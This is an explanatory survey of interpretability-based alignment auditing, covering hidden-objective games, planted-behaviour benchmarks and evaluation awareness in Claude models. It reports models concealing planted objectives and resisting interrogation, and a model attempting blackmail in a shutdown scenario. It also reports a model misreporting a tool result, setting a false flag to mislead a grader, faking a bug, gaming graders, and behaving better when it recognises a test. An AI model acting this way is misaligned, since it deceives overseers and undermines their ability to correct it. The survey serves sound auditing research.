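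Four teams of researchers played the game, and three won. The winners had access to the model's weights and training data, and used SAEs, attacks on the model's behaviour and searches of the data. The losing team could only talk to the model. We can't tell how much the SAEs contributed, because there were so few teams and each winning team used several tools. The same teams can't repeat the game because they now know the answer.

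AI agents can play the game repeatedly. The investigator agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* won 13% of its runs, and 42% when an outer loop pooled the findings of many runs. Interpretability tools and searches of the training data were key to winning. The developers had used this game to improve the agent, so it may win less often on other models.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that these agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one trained on text without the invented documents. They suggest the first SAE may have been little more than a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. In a real audit, nobody knows in advance which documents those are, or whether any exist.

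Anthropic's own test therefore used an NLA and an SAE trained only on generic text. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the target model, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged whether the agent's report had identified the motive. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with the NLA succeeded 12–15% of the time, while agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response and found descriptions that mentioned known reward model biases. Most of these descriptions came from the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The SAE had features for individual habits, including putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive that connects them.

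The comparison favours the NLA in some respects. Its verbalizer is a copy of the target, so it already contained what the target had learned from the invented documents, while an SAE starts without that knowledge. An auditor would build an NLA for a real model in the same way, so the advantage is legitimate, but it does not show that text is a better format than features. The choice of layer is harder to defend. The researchers placed both tools just before the middle of the network, where Lindsey and colleagues had already located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA at the usual depth, two thirds of the way through, produced text about particular habits but not about reward models, so an auditor who did not know the answer could easily have picked the wrong layer.

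Whether the NLA helped also depended on which training data the agents could search. When they could search only the first stage, which contained the invented documents, they often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA brought no benefit. When they could search all the data, they looked mainly at the later stages, apparently assuming that the problem had started there, and the NLA raised their success rate. It helped them connect a habit to its motive, but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found in either case.

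Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the target from Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to resist interrogation. Two black-box methods had occasionally worked on the original. User persona sampling revealed reward-model biases in 1.2% of samples, and having the model continue a third-person account of the assistant's behaviour revealed them in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on the rebuilt model after this training.

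The researchers then tried a public SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents. They added up each feature's activation on the assistant marker and inspected the 20 strongest features. One was active wherever the model showed a bias, whether by giving a country's population in parentheses, using needless decimal places, recommending a film or urging the user to vote, and it was also active on the invented documents. An SAE trained on ordinary text can therefore contain a feature that tracks the common cause of many habits.

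An auditor might still not have recognised the feature. In the original Llama model, it is active mainly on chemistry and other technical writing, so a label based on ordinary text would have described that kind of writing. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that did not.

The same reservation applies to attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues traced the original target's responses and found that features for reward-model bias, active on the assistant marker, contributed to features for particular habits. The graphs thus suggest how the motive leads to the habit, which an NLA's description cannot do. But the researchers already knew the motive, and they did not compare their success with a black-box investigator's. None of the automated audits discussed here gave its agents attribution graphs, so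 the method has no comparable score.

### Secret words and other concealed facts

Smaller secrets allow more controlled comparisons. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model. "Taboo" models give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. The second kind gives advice suited to a user of one particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender. The third obeys an instruction in the prompt written in Base64, an encoding that looks like random characters, but refuses to decode it for the user. In each case, a second, smaller language model receives the output of one tool and guesses the secret.

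The researchers used the logit lens to supply the top tokens from a middle layer. For the SAE, they had to choose among many active features, and ranked them by the score

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar a_f \cdot \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

where ā_f is the feature's average activation on the chosen part of the prompt and d_f is how often it is active in general. If two features are equally strong but one is active half the time and the other once in a thousand tokens, their logarithms are 0.69 and 6.9, so the rare feature scores ten times higher.

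Both tools helped the guesser beat simple baselines. Prefilling helped more, and was among the best methods for all three kinds of secret. The black-box attacks therefore revealed more than the activations did, even though the models had been trained on examples meant to prevent disclosure.

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a related study of Taboo models, shows why a lens works on them. Under the logit lens, the secret word often had a high probability in the middle and later layers. The method averaged these probabilities at layer 32, excluded words the model had already written, and listed the most probable of the rest. In a model whose secret was "smile", one SAE feature for that word was active on many tokens of a response that never mentioned it. The model has to represent the word to give hints about it, and the word has its own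 token, so the secret lies at least partly along a readout direction. Success on this task is therefore weak evidence that an SAE can find content that a lens would miss.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues gave NLAs a harder version of the task. They used 20 Taboo models for each of four base models and asked only neutral questions that had nothing to do with the secret. As before, the verbalizer described the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original's, at the same position p of the same prompt x:

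$$\Delta_p(x) = h_p^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - h_p^{\text{original}}(x)$$

The NLAs recovered most of the secret words. For three of the four models, success rates were highest before the user's question, at the markers that divide the conversation into turns. Positions within the question mostly had success rates below 30%. Success meant that at least one of four descriptions contained the word, which is a lenient standard because a word that appears in 30% of descriptions will appear in at least one of four 76% of the time.

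The researchers also checked whether the NLAs simply produced common nouns. For most models, the descriptions contained the model's own secret much more often than the other models' secrets. The exceptions were the models whose secrets were "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song", because those words also appeared in descriptions of models with other secrets.

Further training helped the verbalizer for Qwen2.5 7B much more than the one for Gemma 3 12B. The researchers rewarded the verbalizers for naming the right word, then tested them on seven secrets not used in that training. The share of descriptions that named the secret rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma. Qwen's descriptions rarely named another model's secret, so its verbalizer had learned to do more than guess nouns.

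Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs on 20 Taboo versions of Qwen3 8B. For six of the secret words, including "snow" and "flag", the NLA identified the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from the layer it was trained on.

### What a fine-tuned model has learned

It is easy to check whether a description contains a secret word, but most audits are meant to find something broader. Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore also used three versions of Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and dangerous sports. An AI agent received a tool's output and tried to state what the fine-tuning had taught, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. The black-box agent received no tool output but could send up to five prompts to both the fine-tuned and the original model.

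The black-box agent averaged 1.80, the NLA 2.67 and an Activation Oracle 3.18. The Activation Difference Lens scored highest, at 3.55. It requires no training, and it applies the logit lens to the difference between the two models' activations, has the model describe that difference, and steers along it. The three tools that read activations needed no queries to the models.

The methods' ranking varied with the subject. On bad medical advice, the NLA scored 2.80, close to the Activation Difference Lens at 2.93 and ahead of the oracle at 2.00. Small differences mean little because the test used only three fine-tuned models, with five runs per method on each. The gap between the NLA and the best method is largest on financial advice, where the repeated openings misled the agent.

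This result complicates any ranking of tools by how much of an activation they cover. The winning method relies partly on readout directions, but it applies them to the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations. Subtracting removes most of what the two models share and leaves mostly the effect of the fine-tuning, which a list of words may describe well enough. But the method requires the original model, and an auditor may not have a version from before the problem arose.

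Five prompts is also a small budget for the black-box agent. A better-equipped one might have closed much of the gap.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested black-box methods and interpretability tools on a much larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, among them flattering the user, secretly favouring Russia's interests and inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a milder or a stricter method, which gave 56 models in all.

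The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the model, and in each condition it received one extra tool. At the end of each run, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times with each combination of model and tool.

With conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The SAE and the logit lens added little for any type of model. The three best tools were all black-box methods in which a helper model writes many varied prompts and collects the answers. Text completion, in which the model continues raw text outside any conversation, raised the success rate to 58.0%. User persona sampling raised it to 53.2% and prefilling to 51.6%. Without the helper, these techniques were no better than conversation.

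The averages hide some of the SAE's successes. Some models express scepticism about AI regulation when discussing particular laws. On the version trained on documents and mildly trained not to confess, the agent found this behaviour in one of 16 runs by conversation and in eight with the SAE. The SAE's features for AI governance and criticism of government gave the agent a real clue, leading it to ask about policy. But methods that need fewer resources also provided this clue. Activation Oracles led to success in 14 runs, and prefilling with the helper in 15.

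In other cases, the agent had a relevant clue but did not use it. One planted behaviour is to pass impossible programming tests by writing the expected answers directly into the code. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for this behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, where a tool produces relevant evidence but doesn't help the investigator reach the right conclusion. A stronger agent might do better with the same features, so the low score partly reflects Haiku 4.5's ability as an investigator.

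The setup may also have limited the SAE. The agent received the 50 strongest features at each token position for 50 general prompts, after a language model had removed positions where the features had no common theme. Such a list is likely to miss a behaviour that appears only in a narrow context. For example, one set of models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the tools that use activations helped find this behaviour. User persona sampling found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the mildly trained versions, because the models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

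### SAE features and linear probes

Another kind of test measures how well a tool detects a labelled property. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that the training examples did not cover. Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect. Probes limited to a small number of SAE features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team responded by giving SAE research a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on 113 labelled datasets, including under difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage for SAE features.

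The harmful-intent result fits the evidence that dictionaries merge, split and omit properties. If a linear probe detects a property that a few features miss, the activation contains information that those features lack. That information might be spread across many other features or left in the reconstruction error.

A probe needs labelled examples of the property it detects, which an auditor may not have. The agents looking for reward-model bias had none because they did not know what to look for. An SAE or an NLA can suggest a property, and a probe can then measure it. The 2025 results suggest that someone who already has labels should usually start with the probe.

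### Knowledge that a model cannot report

Bazzani and Mossing looked for things a model seems unable to say, unlike the planted secrets, which it refuses to say. They gave Qwen3 8B blog posts, book extracts and English essays, and asked for the blogger's age group (out of three), the book's period (out of three between 1700 and 1920) and the essayist's native language (out of nine). They removed texts that stated or directly implied the answer.

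As a baseline, Qwen answered the question from the text itself, with the question worded in 32 ways. It then answered from NLA descriptions of its activations at four to eight random points in the same text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for almost every wording. Since the NLA never receives the text, Bazzani and Mossing take this as evidence that the activations contain knowledge that Qwen cannot report.

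The verbalizer may instead have added inferences of its own. It also produced eight descriptions at each point, so Qwen received a long set of notes about the text, in which unusual wording might already stand out. Researchers could rule out these explanations by giving the original text to a copy of Qwen with similar training and letting it write notes of the same length.

Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it answered from the text alone. The test shows a limit of Qwen's self-report, but for these three questions an auditor could have used Opus to find what the NLA made explicit, without any access to activations.

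Bazzani and Mossing also tested descriptions of a model's conduct. In one test, a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, and they kept cases where Qwen invented a result without admitting it. A judge looked in the NLA's descriptions for signs that Qwen represented the result as false, such as a mention of "mock license records". The judge found such signs in only about 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts. Detection improved when the NLA described an average over more tokens, until the averaged span became longer than the invented passage. The results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare NLAs.

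Another test measured whether the NLA's descriptions showed why a model had made a mistake. Qwen answered 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option, then one in which the square marked a wrong option. In some cases, it chose the marked option but answered correctly without the square, so the square had caused the error. In others, it gave the same wrong answer either way. A judge had to tell these two kinds of error apart from the NLA's description at the last square. Scores did not improve after the first 100 training steps, or with any of the changes that helped on other tests.

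Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite a related result by Karvonen and colleagues, in which NLAs and several other tools were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether editing the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

### The scores side by side

The comparisons use different models, investigators and scoring rules, so the numbers can be compared only within a row or between rows for the same task.

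| Tool | Task | Baseline | Result with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE trained on generic text | Find the hidden objective, no training data | Under 3% without an NLA | No reliable gain |
| NLA | Find the hidden objective, no training data | Under 3% without an NLA | 12–15% |
| Logit lens and SAE | Guess a concealed fact | Prefilling, among the best methods | Better than simple baselines, worse than prefilling |
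| NLA on activation differences, Qwen2.5 7B | Name a secret word | 9.2% before further training; no black-box score | 35.8% after further training |
| NLA on activation differences | State what fine-tuning taught, graded 1–5 | Black-box agent: 1.80 | 2.67 |
| Activation Oracle | State what fine-tuning taught, graded 1–5 | Black-box agent: 1.80 | 3.18 |
| Activation Difference Lens | State what fine-tuning taught, graded 1–5 | Black-box agent: 1.80 | 3.55 |
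| Logit lens or SAE | Find one of 14 planted behaviours | Conversation: 35.5%; best black-box tool: 58.0% | Little or no gain over conversation |
| A few SAE features | Detect harmful intent in unfamiliar requests | Linear probe: nearly perfect | Clearly worse |
| NLA | Infer a writer's age, period or native language | Qwen3 8B with the text | More accurate for almost every wording; Opus 4.8 does better from the text |
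| Attribution graph | Trace the hidden objective to a habit | None | Traced by researchers who knew the answer; no score |

### Planted behaviours may be easier to find

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject tends to leave a trace in the activations even when the prompt is unrelated to that subject. This is why the NLAs could identify a Taboo model's secret from the markers before the user's question. A behaviour that emerged gradually from varied training might leave no such trace. Cywiński and colleagues tried to reduce the trace in two of their three settings by mixing at least ten times as much unrelated conversation into the fine-tuning data.

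In *AuditBench*, how a behavior was planted mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents and mildly trained not to confess. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on models trained on demonstrations and strictly trained not to confess, and there no tool beat conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the first group but lowered it by about 4 points on the strictly trained models.

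One likely reason is that a model trained on documents has learned a verbal description of its own behaviour, which gives a tool that produces words or topics something definite to find. A model trained only on demonstrations may have no such description. The hidden-objective game is one of the easier tests in this respect, because its target learned about reward models from documents before learning to exploit them. The NLA's 12–15% may therefore be too high for a motive that no training text described.

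Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. Researchers trained these models specifically not to reveal the behaviour under questioning, whereas direct questions may reveal a behaviour that a model learned by accident. These tests could therefore understate how well black-box methods work in practice. The direction of the overall bias is unknown, which is a reason to test each tool on several kinds of planted behaviour.

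### Reading the answer from the prompt

An interpretability method can also score well by recovering the text around an activation and drawing conclusions from it. This objection applies to the invented clerical results because the transcript shows that the tool failed. Anyone who reads the transcript can work out that the result is false, and so could a verbalizer that recovers enough of it. The judge rarely raises false alarms on the honest transcripts, but that doesn't show whether Qwen's activations encoded the falsehood or the verbalizer inferred it.

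Some designs limit the problem. With Taboo models, a reader can sometimes guess the word from the hints, so Bazzani and Mossing took the activation from the start of the assistant's turn, before the model had written any hints. Their test with the black squares limits the problem further. Both groups of prompts contain the same kind of misleading hint and are matched for question difficulty, so recovering the prompt does not reveal which errors the hint caused. This is also one of the tests on which NLAs stopped improving earliest.

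The clearest test uses an NLA to describe activation differences at positions before the user's question. Information moves only from earlier positions to later ones, so the question cannot affect these activations. The text up to that point is a standard system prompt and some markers, identical for both models. When the NLA's description of these positions contains the secret word, the word cannot have come from the prompt.

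## What the tools have shown on production models

Production models contain no planted secret, so investigators have no known answer to check a tool's output against. To judge whether a model is safe before release, developers rely heavily on simulated scenarios in which it could do harm. Those scenarios are informative only if the model would behave the same way in real use. Recent models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, in which case the evidence would be in its activations. Anthropic has looked for this unstated recognition in its Claude models using SAE features, NLAs and the J-lens.

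### How often descriptions mention a test

In one of Anthropic's scenarios, an AI assistant learns that the person who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and could use this for blackmail. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the person, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

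To find out how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues collected transcripts from seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, generated a description for each token, and had a language model judge whether the description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model's judgment on 97% of them.

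By this count, Opus 4.6 showed awareness of being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks. The rate was 16% in a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, though the model never mentioned a test in its text. Anthropic's plain-language summary gives both figures and reports a rate below 1% for real Claude.ai conversations whose users had agreed to let their data be used for training. The method also flagged two of 50 internal programming sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat that 4% as a rough noise level. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its text.

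The percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sampled. If each description has an independent chance p of mentioning a test, the share of transcripts that count as aware is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{50}$$

A share of 26% then means that p is only 0.6%, or about one description in 170. With the same p, sampling 10 tokens would give a share of 6%, and sampling 200 would give 70%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions. The gap between 26% and under 1% is informative because the same rule produced both figures.

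The makeup of the 26% is less clear. One description that counted as aware on SWE-bench was "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model can recognise a well-known set of problems without expecting to be graded. The verbalizer could also have recognised the format from a rough impression of the text and supplied the name itself.

The method also misses cases. In the blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 said it was in a test more often than the NLA's descriptions mentioned one. One reason is that the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. But even at tokens right next to the model's own statement, the descriptions did not mention a test.

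### Making a scenario look more or less like a test

Researchers cannot directly observe whether a model believes a scenario is a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect this belief. In one experiment, they steered Opus 4.6 with the difference between its activations on a prompt stating that it was being tested and those on a matched prompt. Adding this vector raised the NLA rate on all six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the rate. The same happened on sets of exam questions where the model never mentioned a test.

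The increase is weak evidence because the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA describes, so the verbalizer may just have described the vector they added. A re-analysis of three alignment evaluations is more convincing. The NLA rate and the rate at which the model itself mentioned a test both fell as the researchers subtracted more of the vector.

In another experiment, they left the activations unchanged and had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice question about identifying a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The NLA rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were within the noise. But the rewriting also removed the exam format, so a verbalizer that infers "evaluation" from that format would show the same drop.

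These results are good evidence that the rate rises and falls with the signs of a test, but they do not show whether the target model or the verbalizer draws the conclusion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that the verbalizer can make few inferences of its own because it receives a single activation, so they prefer an NLA to asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. A model answering that question could combine clues it had not put together while responding, or it could answer dishonestly.

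### Removing the recognition in the blackmail scenario

A description can mention a test even if recognising the test did not affect the response. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an intervention on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that tests for such an effect. While the model processed the emails in the blackmail scenario, its J-lens readouts contained "leverage" at the mention of the affair, and "threat" and "shutdown" at the news of its replacement. They also contained "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

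Gurnee and colleagues took the tokens that ranked in the top 20 at some point in six versions of the prompt and chose 28 that suggest an artificial situation, such as "fake", "scenario", "simulation" and "testing". They removed the J-lens vectors for these tokens at every position, across the layers where the readouts are meaningful, and ran the model 30 times on each version. The share of runs in which the model stated that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13 in 180 (7%).

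The fall from 71% to 3% is limited evidence, because removing the vectors for "fake" and "scenario" makes it harder for the model to state the suspicion, even if the model still represents it in another form. The blackmail attempts are better evidence, because nothing in the intervention directly promotes blackmail. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If the removal made no difference and all the runs were independent, the probability that all 13 attempts would fall in the altered half would be about 1 in 10,000. However, the runs share six prompts, so they are not fully independent.

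The removal may have affected more than the model's ability to recognize a test. A model can also use the concepts "fake", "experiment" and "hypothetical" to doubt a claim or consider an alternative, and in other experiments, removing J-space content indiscriminately had damaged Sonnet 4.5's reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues compared the altered runs with unaltered ones. Comparing them with runs that lacked 28 unrelated but equally active vectors would show how much of the increase comes from removing active vectors in general.

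In most of the altered runs, Sonnet 4.5 still declined, giving reasons such as "blackmail is wrong regardless of my situation". So recognising the test was only one of the causes of its good behaviour in this scenario. Gurnee and colleagues note that the result agrees with earlier findings that evaluation awareness inhibits misaligned actions.

### Rates in newer models

Anthropic now includes measurements of silent awareness in its system cards, the reports that developers publish with each major model. The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has separate sections on measuring this awareness, on inhibiting its internal representations, and on silent awareness of a grader during training. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of public notes on the card, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural audit, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Anthropic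 judged this rate low enough, together with other evidence, to trust its picture of the model's unusual behaviour.

The notes also break the results down by turn:

| Signs of awareness in a turn | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear signs in the activations | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

The model mentioned a test in 1.1% of turns, and the internal measurement clearly detected awareness in only about a quarter of those. The NLA had a similar problem in the blackmail scenario. Either the internal methods often miss awareness, or a model can write that it is in a test without strongly representing this at the points where researchers look. Either way, a low internal rate is not good evidence that a model believed the scenario was real.

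Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 again says that evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading occur at significant rates and are not always visible in the text. According to a summary of the Claude Fable 5 card by the agency Digital Applied (2026), in programming environments where the grader is easy to game, about 24% of training episodes contained hidden awareness of being graded, and in 6% the model actively exploited it. The awareness mostly affected presentation, such as hedging and displays of openness, and not the code itself.

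The most recent figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored the awareness the investigator found from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readouts connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

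*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The score doesn't measure this effect. It requires a connection to a choice, but that connection is a judge's interpretation of the readouts. Measuring the effect requires changing the awareness and comparing the responses, as Gurnee and colleagues did with Sonnet 4.5.

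Outsiders can make a rough version of this comparison without access to activations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a test environment that tempts the model to cheat and added a line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's fell from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work, done in a couple of days, as very tentative, and the main comparison tests only one added line. The experiment measures the effect of telling the model about a test, which may differ from the effect of the model recognising one on its own.

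In an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Repeating the evaluation with that awareness suppressed in the newer models would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the improvement disappeared, but survived a control intervention of the same strength, awareness would be the better explanation.

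### A reply in Russian

Interpretability tools have also helped explain responses that surprised the developers. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 describes Activation Oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools that researchers tried out in the alignment assessment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs in the same assessment.

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the user wrote in English about a personal crisis and mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This inference appeared in the descriptions before the word "vodka" did. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

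They then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions of five transcripts, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The descriptions persistently mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model wrote anything in it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, which would not happen if the descriptions were naming languages at random.

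Because the idea kept appearing with so little basis in the prompts, the researchers suspected faulty training data. If someone had translated a Russian user's message into English but left the response in Russian, the model would learn to look for hints of the user's original language. The researchers later found such examples in the training data.

This is the strongest published case because the descriptions led to a prediction about something outside the model that anyone with the data could check. The examples show that the model could have learned the habit from them, but only training a model without them would show whether they caused it.

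### A correct answer that contradicts the tool

In another case from the audit, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code-execution tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately.

According to the NLA's descriptions, the model had computed 491 before it called the tool, and later used that answer instead of the tool's. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph built from SAE features, which supported the same account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. The model attended to both when it wrote the final answer, but more strongly to its own result.

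These tools don't settle whether the model meant to deceive. The NLA's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model misreported the answer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model noticed the discrepancy at that point without having planned to hide it. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to an Opus 4.6 transcript with a similar silent correction. "Hiding" appeared before the wrong output arrived, and "secret" appeared immediately after it. Gurnee and colleagues attribute "hiding" to the system prompt, which described tool outputs as hidden from the user. Without that context, the two words could suggest an earlier intention to conceal. The attribution graph doesn't show the motive either, since it traces only the number.

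### A false flag in a script

During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task. It used one anyway and added a variable to its script called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The model gave no reason in its text, but the NLA's descriptions referred to a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it.

No independent check supports this interpretation. The researchers studied a simpler case of the same kind in the even-number experiment on Opus 4.6, but that experiment doesn't show what the activations in the Mythos transcript contained. The script contains a macro and a statement that it has no macro, so a verbalizer that had recovered part of the script could have produced a guess of deception.

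Anthropic also looks for such behaviour on a larger scale. According to *Section 4b*, another set of notes on the Mythos Preview card, an automated pipeline periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and monitored them using SAE features for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. *White-Box Interpretability* lists feature labels including "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers used gradients to find the features that mattered for a given response, but a gradient gives only a local estimate of how much each feature mattered, and a label such as "guilt" is an interpretation.

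In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic concludes from interpretability analyses that the model knows its reckless or destructive actions are transgressive while it takes them. Active features labeled as transgression could support that conclusion, but they could also be active because the text describes a transgression. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by comparing feature activity when the model takes an action and when it reads a transcript of someone else doing the same thing.

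### Cases chosen by people who knew what to look for

In an internal programming session, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a codebase, then decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The J-lens readout contained "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" before its text contained any word related to deception. But a 5,000-token transcript, read at 40 layers with ten words per list, yields two million words, so an investigator is likely to find a fitting one somewhere, particularly if they already know what the model did. The more persuasive evidence is that "fake" filled the readout throughout the passage in which the model wavered between faking the bug and trying again.

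Opus 4.6 occasionally repeated a wrong answer, such as 48, even though its own calculations kept giving 24. Before using the NLA, Anthropic's researchers already suspected that the model had memorised mathematics problems with wrong answers. The NLA's descriptions fit that suspicion, so they are weaker evidence than the descriptions in the Russian case, which first suggested an explanation there.

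The published cases also give little evidence of how often the tools fail. Investigators choose which parts of a long transcript to describe, and they have no reason to report every transcript on which the descriptions were useless. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reduce the risk of error by looking for recurring themes and checking hypotheses with other methods. They also found that SAE features generally supported the NLA's descriptions, although the features were usually broader than the claims in those descriptions.

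### What outsiders can check

All of these findings concern Claude models, and almost all come from Anthropic, which has the weights, the training data and the finished NLAs. External review does not yet provide an independent check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at the AI evaluation organisation METR, reviewed a section on misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they state that they relied solely on that report and that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. They expect different terms for future reviews. A reviewer who sees only a developer's report cannot check whether a feature or a description was typical of the transcripts it came from.

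Outside researchers can repeat much of the procedure on open models. Anthropic has released its NLA training code and trained NLAs for several open models, and Neuronpedia provides a public interface to these NLAs and to J-lens readouts. Researchers can sample 50 tokens from benchmark problems and from ordinary conversations, compare the rates, and rewrite the problems to look more realistic. They can also repeat the blackmail ablation with the control that the Sonnet 4.5 experiment needs. This work can test whether the methods are sound, but it cannot confirm the 26% or 43% figures, which depend on activations that only Anthropic can record.

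## When a description of an internal state explains a response

Suppose an NLA describes an activation as "the model believes it is being tested", and the model then declines to blackmail anyone. An investigator may conclude that the model behaved well because it recognised a test. That conclusion combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | In the example | Evidence needed |
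|---|---|---|
| The factor is represented | Something in the activation differs between tests and real use | A readout that works on new prompts, and works better than on a network with random weights |
| The model uses it | Changing that part of the activation changes responses | An intervention that has more effect than comparable control changes |
| It caused this response | Without it, the model would have responded differently here | The same intervention on this prompt |
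| The description names it correctly | It is a belief about being tested, not something that accompanies tests | Prompts and interventions for which rival names predict different results |

Evidence for one claim about a model is a poor substitute for evidence for another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured awareness of tests in 37 open models in several ways, including the models' own judgments, probes on their activations and changes in their behaviour. Only one of the 15 correlations between measures was significant. How well a model recognised transcripts of tests did not correlate significantly with how well a probe could use its activations to distinguish tests from real use.

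### Controls for each claim

Even the claim that a model represents a factor needs a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found activity related to social emotions. The paper reports a similar artefact in a language model with random weights. Although the model had learned nothing about sentiment, a probe could predict better than chance whether a film review was positive.

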